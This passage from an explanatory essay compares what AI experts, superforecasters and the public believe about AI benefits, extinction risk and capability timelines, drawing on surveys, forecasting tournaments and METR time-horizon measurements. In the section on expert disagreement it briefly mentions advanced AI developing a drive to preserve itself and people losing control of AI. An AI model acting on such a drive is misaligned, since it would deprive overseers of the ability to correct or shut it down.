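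Several of the experts' worst mistakes came from untested assumptions, including that caesium would behave the same way in peat as in clay, that BSE would behave like scrapie, and that flu pandemics come in cycles. Outsiders can often spot such an assumption before the outcome is known by asking whether anyone has tested it under the relevant conditions. But this usually takes technical knowledge. Ecologists, for example, were better placed than farmers to see that the assumption about caesium was wrong. When a model is untested, specialists from neighbouring fields are likely to be more useful critics than the general public.

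Experts do best when they can compare large groups of exposed and unexposed people, and when teams with different employers reach the same result. They also have a large advantage when the harm is spread too thinly for anyone to see. No German could have noticed 1,100 additional deaths a year among more than 800,000 from all causes. Comparing a visible danger with an invisible one takes statistics, and people who rely on what they have seen or read in the news will tend to fear a nuclear reactor more than a coal plant.

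Experts have much less of an advantage over lay people when a harm takes years to appear. The swine flu experts learned within one winter that they had been wrong. The human form of BSE takes about a decade to develop, so the lack of human cases in the late 1980s was almost no evidence that beef was safe. By the time the first cases appeared, people had been eating infected beef for years.

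## How do AI experts and the public differ about AI?

AI experts expect far more good from AI than the public does, but the two groups worry about many of the same harms. Experts also disagree widely among themselves about whether AI could destroy humanity. These findings come from opinion surveys, which don't show how accurate experts' predictions about AI have been.

### A wide gap on benefits

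*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known comparison, based on two surveys Pew Research Center ran in 2024. In August, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Between August and October, it surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States, whom it found among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

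| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm me personally | 15% | 43% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
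| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |

Pew also found large gaps on the economy, medical care and education. The experts weren't always less worried than the public, even about employment. 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, and about three-quarters of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers.

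Some of these answers differ without conflicting. On the question about personal benefit, an expert who expects to benefit from AI and a translator who expects to suffer may both be right, because each is answering about their own life and someone who builds AI for a living is well placed to gain from it.

The high share of men among the experts explains only a little of the gap. Overall, 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, including 63% of the men and 36% of the women, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50%. Even the female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public, of whom 22% expected a positive effect.

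The two groups largely agree on regulation. Both feared that the government would do too little, and 53% of the experts and 62% of the public had little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively. More than half of each group also wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

A larger survey found the same combination of agreement and disagreement. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) wrote to 99,516 people who had written AI papers in June and July 2024. They analysed 4,260 replies, about 4% of those invited, from more than 90 countries. For the public's views, they used a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, from which they had borrowed some of their questions.

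Only 9% of the AI researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. Fewer than 1% said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But when the two groups picked possible harms from a list, they chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from many countries and were surveyed a year after the British public, although the British researchers did not answer very differently from the rest.

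Asking whether AI is good or bad on balance can hide a good deal of worry. In a 2025 study of 2,352 AI scientists, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into types according to how similar their answers are. They compared the scientists with a survey of the public. O’Donovan and colleagues give the shares:

| Type | Scientists | Public |
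|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous (no clear leaning) | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Scientists were about twice as likely as the public to be ambivalent. The ambivalent and sceptical types together make up 50% of the scientists and 46% of the public. If the sceptics also consider the risks high, scientists are at least as likely as laypeople to see serious risks, and the main difference is that scientists more often see large benefits as well. Seeing both departs from the usual pattern of the affect heuristic, in which useful technologies seem safe. In a survey like Pew's, an ambivalent scientist who thinks the benefits will slightly outweigh the risks counts as an optimist, even if they also fear a catastrophe.

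*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), a more recent comparison, found both groups more pessimistic. It surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public, mostly Europeans, in 2025. Among the public, 83% said AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of the practitioners, and 77% expected its future effect to be negative, compared with 51% of the practitioners. The survey also listed areas where AI might be beneficial, including healthcare and research, and 56% of the public saw no net benefit in any of them, compared with 21% of the practitioners.

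The direction of this gap matches the larger surveys, but the percentages mean little. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people fill in one another's surveys. Nearly a third of the people they counted as the public worked in other parts of the technology industry. People with strong feelings about AI were probably also more likely to take part.

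### How heavily each group weighs risk

Two people can agree on how risky and how useful a technology is but disagree about whether it is good overall, because one gives more weight to the risk. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, tried to measure this difference in weighting. They gave 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "creates many jobs" or "considers humans as a threat". Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements on six-point scales for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value.

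The experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, and viewed them more favourably. The difference in perceived risk is compatible with UCL's finding that researchers and the public mostly share the same worries, since people can agree on which harms matter most but disagree on how large they are.

The researchers then calculated how well the risk and benefit ratings predicted the overall value. In simplified form,

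overall value = constant + b × benefit − c × risk

where b and c are the weights that fit a group's answers best. For the public, c was about half of b. For the experts, it was about a third. Suppose one development is two points riskier than another. The public will value them equally if the riskier one is also one point more useful, but for the experts two-thirds of a point is enough. Both groups therefore gave benefits more weight than risks, and the experts did so to a greater extent.

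Better information might narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates of risk and benefit. The gap in how much weight they give each is closer to a difference in values. These weights are uncertain, however. The scale for benefit ran from "useless" to "useful" and the one for value from "negative" to "positive", and many people may treat these as nearly the same question, which would exaggerate the importance of benefit. The risk ratings also covered only personal risk to the respondent. Brauner and colleagues asked about risk to society too, but left it out of the analysis because the answers were so similar. Since both groups used the same scales, the finding that experts give risk less weight is more reliable than the exact fractions.

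### What people inside a frontier company expect

Most of the experts in these surveys work at universities or at companies that do not build the strongest models. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,334 Anthropic employees with 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Anthropic surveyed its own staff, and a polling company surveyed the public through an opt-in online panel.

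The two groups broadly agreed about what AI could already do, but not about what it would be able to do later. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. (When the polling company repeated the question in September, the public's figure was 44%.) On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, and American workers expected 28%. The researchers put each person's answers into an economic model to estimate how fast the American economy would grow in 2030 if that person were right. The median result was 17.1% for the staff and 5.4% for the public.

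Part of this gap probably comes from different experience. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. Much of a software company's work is writing code, which AI does unusually well, so a programmer and a nurse could both be right about their own jobs. People who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to join a company that is trying to build such a system, and many employees own part of the company. The survey options differed too, since the public could answer "don't know" while the staff could only skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left those answers out.

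Among both experts and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. The public's lower expectations therefore seem to come from different beliefs about AI's abilities rather than different ideas about how the labour market works.

These questions were about what AI will be able to do, and people with high expectations may still fear it. A month after this survey, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI consider their strongest models too unsafe to release. People can also fear AI without expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, described a public that fears that AI will weaken basic human abilities and that nobody can really control it.

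### Why a top worry is not a probability

The UCL survey is best known for its open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the researchers' answers mentioned an existential risk, such as human extinction. More common answers included malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), written by the team member who classified most of the answers, reports that the share was about the same in universities and in industry. The team concluded that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology, and that the public debate gives extinction too much attention.

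The figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. The team had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, the most one could reasonably count as worry about AI escaping human control. The true share is probably lower, because some answers fell into more than one category and some had little to do with catastrophe.

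Another large survey seems to contradict this one. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the long-term effects of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on how the question was worded, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

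Both results can be true of the same people. For example, 100 researchers might each see a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity and a 95% chance that it will flood elections with fake videos. If the UCL team asked for their greatest worry, 97 might name the videos and three might name extinction. A journalist could then accurately report either that only 3% of researchers worry most about extinction or that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance of it. People often worry most about what is likely, close at hand or connected with their own work. The UCL question is useful because it shows what worries researchers most, but a government can't learn from it how likely they think a catastrophe is.

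Still, the combination is strange, because a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than almost anything else on the list could cause. Either researchers do not rank their worries by expected harm, or many who write "5%" do not fully believe it. The first is very likely, since hardly anyone ranks worries that way. The second is also plausible, because the form of a question can strongly affect the answer.

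O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts survey for a different reason. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a single probability hides how varied and uncertain their views are. This objection has some merit, since training language models doesn't teach people to forecast extinction. But a government deciding whether to permit superhuman AI needs some estimate of the danger, and a list of worries doesn't provide one. The UCL team also takes the variety of answers it collected as a sign that the people closest to AI are the most uncertain about it, as MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict. That doesn't follow, because people can have different worries and still each be quite certain.

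### How experts disagree with one another

Some experts give numbers that are almost as far apart as numbers can be. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, mentions two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%. ("P(doom)" is the field's slang for this probability.)

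Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning to find out the reasons for such disagreements. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

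| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

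Academics and industry professionals gave similar answers, but safety researchers answered very differently from both. Participants who thought of future AI as a tool without goals of its own usually thought that its users could switch it off and that others were exaggerating the danger. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself tended to take the risk of catastrophe seriously. Even so, 77% of all participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

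The safety researchers' averages deserve little weight. All of them are multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example), which suggests that only seven people answered. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the survey. Since the field attracts people who are already worried, a gap in this direction was likely however large the risk actually is.

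Field argues that many experts are sceptical because they do not know the research on AI safety. One of the central ideas in that research is instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of the participants knew this concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Participants who knew more about safety research tended to be more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the other participants.

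This explanation applies the deficit model to experts instead of the public, and it has the same weakness. Worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may come before the knowledge. The link is also weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. In the same survey, Field gave participants one of four short texts to read, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why advanced AI may be hard to control. The texts barely changed their opinions. This result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the arguments, though a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for knowing the subject.

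Experts' views also differ by employer. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The UCL survey found that researchers at companies were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI. As with Kraus's toxicologists, it is unclear whether these experts held their opinions before they took their jobs.

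### The tournament on human extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, held a tournament on risks to humanity this century. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first made forecasts alone, then debated in teams and could revise their forecasts. The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

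The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as high. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. The groups argued for months, with money at stake, but their estimates hardly converged.

The makeup of the expert group could explain part of the difference. The experts were volunteers, and a months-long debate about the end of the world appeals most to people who take the possibility seriously. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts also had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. A random sample of AI researchers might have given a lower estimate, although the median in the AI Impacts survey, which drew on a much broader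 group, was 5% for a somewhat wider range of outcomes.

The superforecasters' record was on short-range questions, and few of them knew much about AI. The tournament also ended just before the release of ChatGPT, so neither group's forecasts reflect later progress in AI.

The institute followed up in 2023 with a smaller project, in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. The two groups mostly agreed about what would happen in the next few years, but disagreed about how much to trust a chain of reasoning about something that has never happened. The sceptics started from the observation that drastic change is rare and usually slow, while the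 worried group thought that a new kind of intelligence made the past a poor guide. Both groups saw a substantial chance that AI would turn out very badly over the next thousand years, so much of their disagreement was about timing.

### One in twenty or one in fifteen million?

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when the institute showed people examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds in the form "1 in X".

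The second answer is 750,000 times lower than the first, which reduces the expected deaths from 400 million to about 530. One of the institute's staff wrote in the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the size of the effect surprised the staff. The second version changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so the survey can't show how much each change contributed.

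A likely explanation is that most people have an impression of the danger but no number for it, so they choose one that sounds right on the scale they are given. "Very unlikely" sounds like 1% or 5% on a scale from 0 to 100, but like one in a million when expressed as odds. The examples probably had a similar effect, since reading about the odds of dying from lightning gives people a reason to consider much smaller numbers.

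Experts may be less susceptible, since many had thought about their estimates before anyone asked, but they are still affected. The AI Impacts survey asked different groups of authors about extinction in different words. The median estimate was 5% when the question was about AI in general, and 10% when it was about people losing control of AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Mentioning a specific cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

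The answer format can even reverse a comparison between experts and the public. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was 1%. The public's median is five times higher if people answer in percentages, and 150,000 times lower if they answer in odds. Polls about extinction are much better at showing change. If the public's median rises from one year to the next with the same format and wording, people have probably become more worried, even if neither median is a good measure of how likely they think extinction is.

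## Whose forecasts about AI have held up?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction by 2100, but participants in the 2022 tournament on human extinction also answered questions with much nearer dates, some of which now have answers. Surveys about when AI will match human workers began before the tournament, and since 2025 one panel has asked experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions.

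### The tournament's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the 169 participants in a forecasting tournament performed. The tournament had 172 questions, and 38 of them had answers by mid-2025. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests. MATH contains competition maths problems, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from dozens of subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school pupils, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

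| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' measures how strongly that result favours the experts, and the four ratios run from about 2.2 to 3.7. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so it is safer to treat them as little more than a single surprise, which favours the experts by about three to one. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would require the results to be independent.

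The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in other technologies, where their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the two groups' respective predictions of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. Different specialists answered the climate and AI questions, but some of the experts' lead on AI may come from a general optimism about technology that happened to match AI's progress.

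Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Educated members of the public did much worse. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like placing at the 3rd percentile. Part of the gap may arise because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and laypeople who answer in percentages tend to give such events far too much probability. The score covers nuclear weapons and hydrogen as well as AI, so it does not show how badly the public misjudged AI in particular.

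Individual forecasters, including the experts, failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That may have been enough to beat the assumption of no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

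### An early date from the public

An older survey seems to show laypeople far ahead of the experts. In June 2018, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They asked how likely the development of high-level machine intelligence was, meaning machines that are better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. The median respondent put the chance of this by 2028 at 54%.

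Researchers expected a much longer wait. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues, who later ran the AI Impacts survey on extinction, asked 352 machine-learning researchers a similar question, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by about 2061. Other polls of specialists gave similar dates. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes one from a 2011 conference, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports another from late 2019. The 2023 AI Impacts survey, which *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) summarises, gave an earlier date.

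| Year of survey | Who answered | What AI must be able to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 35 conference participants | Match human intelligence | 2050 |
| 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2018 | 2,000 American adults | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median human | About 2028 |
| 2019 | AI and machine-learning researchers | Every or almost every task people can do now | 2060 |
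| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | All tasks, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |

The researchers' forecasts have moved both later and earlier. When Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019, the group's combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small enough that this could be due to chance. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier.

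The wording explains some of the gap between the public and the researchers. A machine that outperformed the typical lawyer, driver and bookkeeper could meet the public's definition but not the researchers', which required it to do every task, and at a lower cost. Wording also changed the researchers' own answers. When Grace and colleagues asked them about machines that could do every occupation, instead of every task, their 50% date was 122 years away instead of 45. Since that small change moved one group's answer by 77 years, a 33-year gap between two differently worded surveys is weak evidence of a real disagreement.

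The form of the answer also matters. Zhang and Dafoe asked people for the chance of success by several set dates, starting with 2028, rather than for a year. The 54% figure is close to the middle of the scale, and people who have no idea how likely something is often say "fifty-fifty". An average can also hide wide disagreement. *When Will AI Transform Society?* reports a Swedish survey in which people generally expected medical advances from AI fairly soon but differed greatly over when to expect artificial general intelligence.

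Laypeople may still have seen something the researchers missed. A researcher in 2016 knew in detail what AI systems could not do, and may have taken each obstacle as a sign that progress would be slow. A layperson who had watched phones and search engines improve might have expected the improvement to continue. The tournament slightly supports this idea, since the specialists there also underestimated AI.

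What happens by 2028 will not be strong evidence of whether the public or the researchers forecast better. The researchers in 2016 gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2025, which suggests perhaps 13% by 2028. If the technology arrives by then, the public will have given that outcome about four times as much probability as the researchers did, and if it doesn't, about half as much. The public's forecast could also fail on a technicality, because its definition covers physical work such as plumbing and nursing, while most forecasts of imminent superhuman AI are about work done at a computer.

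By 2026, members of the public expected slower AI progress than experts did. If the public had a good sense of the speed of AI in 2018, it would probably have kept that sense.

### The panel of spring 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and compares their answers with those of a sample of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Participants forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

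The superforecasters had been the more sceptical group in 2022, but now their dates were the earliest. They had also revised their views the most. The panel rates how much a technology changes society on a ten-level scale devised by the American forecaster Nate Silver, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the level that superforecasters expected AI to reach by 2040 rose by 0.39 on average, compared with 0.20 for the experts and 0.07 for the public. Tetlock found that good forecasters readily admit mistakes, so these revisions count in the superforecasters' favour, even though they also mean that the earlier forecasts were too low.

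### Scoring the forecasts for 2026

The eight-hour question relies on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. It then fits a curve for each system, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In simplified form,

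chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a task takes a human expert, and b reflects how quickly the AI's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve gives 80%. In METR's original paper of March 2025, it was about a fifth of the 50% horizon (which corresponds to a b of about 0.86). Neither horizon says how long an AI system works. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

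When the panel's survey opened, the longest 80% horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The panel's median forecasts for the longest by the end of 2026 were 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That already exceeded the public's median forecast and was only 18 minutes below the experts'.

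Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, and the 50% horizon is still five times the 80% horizon, then the 80% horizon is now about eight hours. The table compares this estimate with the forecasts.

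| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Estimate for November ÷ forecast | Forecast year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2.7 | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2.4 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2.3 | 2028 |

All three groups' forecasts were therefore probably far too low, and AI may have reached the eight-hour mark two years before the superforecasters expected it and 11 years before the public did. The five-to-one ratio is approximate, but a forecast of 3.5 hours would be high enough only if the 80% horizon were less than about an eleventh of the 50% horizon. The superforecasters came closest on both questions, but their forecast for 2026 differed from the public's by only half an hour, and all three groups missed by much more than that.

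People who followed the measure closely were surprised too. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March the forecast already seemed much too low, as Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Extending the long-run trend, which worked so well in the tournament, would have given an even lower forecast of slightly less than 20 hours.

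The time horizon figures are also imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time would barely change. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found it much easier for AI to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. These problems affect the interpretation of the horizons more than the panel's scores, because the panel was predicting METR's published number.

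A long time horizon does not mean AI can do a person's job. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, and a computer can mark the answers. The human times come from people new to the project. For the November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

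Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, arguing that the whole time-horizon approach exaggerates what AI can do. He used data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google, and his ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He compares these with a horizon of 26.7 hours, which was extrapolated from another index, not measured by METR, so his claim that the gap is more than a hundredfold is shaky. Some real requests are also too vague for anyone to complete, or simply impossible. But even a horizon of 3 hours would be 15 times as long as 12 minutes. A layperson who answered "2037" while picturing a day's work in an ordinary office may turn out to be less wrong than METR's results suggest.

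### 2050 or 2027?

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do nearly all intellectual work differ far more. The panel defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

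Reporting this as "experts expect AGI in 2050" would leave out the other 20%. Combining the two medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance does not reach 50% until the later 2050s.

The question is also about what panelists will agree on, which may differ from what is true. The pseudonymous writer titotal found that similar wording had caused confusion in an earlier round. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would describe progress by 2030 as "rapid", then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress, an error it later corrected. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 20% to say so if it doesn't. That person should answer 36% (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). On AGI, the wording could instead make progress look slower than experts expect, because an expert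 who expects colleagues to be slow to agree that AGI has arrived should give a later date than their own estimate of its arrival.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, expects all this much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

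Definitions do not explain this gap, since beating top experts is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional. The panel's limit on cost and the project's assumption of no slowdown could explain a few years of it, but hardly two decades. New evidence had also appeared since the spring. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% even under their most aggressive model.

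Outsiders cannot check much of this evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it was open to more than one interpretation. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

The AI Futures Project has been open about its own mixed record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Progress in 2026 then began to outrun their revised forecasts. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group has therefore erred in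 both directions, which counts against the suspicion that it always leans towards alarm. But Kokotajlo's forecast moved by more than a year within a few months, and it could easily move again.

Events by the start of 2028 will test the project's forecasts better than the panel's. If AI surpasses top experts at virtually everything by then, the panel's forecast of 2050 will look badly wrong. If it doesn't, that will count only mildly against the project, which gave it roughly even odds. It would count more against the project if there were still no superhuman AI researcher, unless companies had slowed down on purpose.

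### From capability to catastrophe

Forecasting what AI will be able to do is a different skill from judging whether it will cause a catastrophe, and the institute found no sign in its tournament that the two are related. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. The test is limited because it used only 38 questions and most forecasts covered less than three years. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

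There is also a simple reason why better forecasts of AI progress may not settle the dispute over extinction. Leaving aside disasters caused by weaker systems,

chance of catastrophe = chance of superhuman AI × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

Test scores and time horizons bear mainly on the first factor, which many forecasters already think is high. Superforecasters on the 2026 panel put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Raising this to 100% would increase the product by only a quarter. In 2022, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 0.38%. Increasing that by a quarter gives about 0.48%, still far below the AI experts' 3%.

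Most of that gap must therefore come from the second factor. An earlier arrival could increase that factor by leaving less time for safety research. The size of that increase is a matter of judgment, which none of the 38 questions tested.

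## If experts knew better, should they decide?

No group has yet shown that it can accurately estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Even if one had, people could still disagree about whether this gave it the right to decide for everyone else. Lawyers and philosophers have long debated this question, mostly for older dangers such as chemicals and nuclear weapons.

### The case for expert authority

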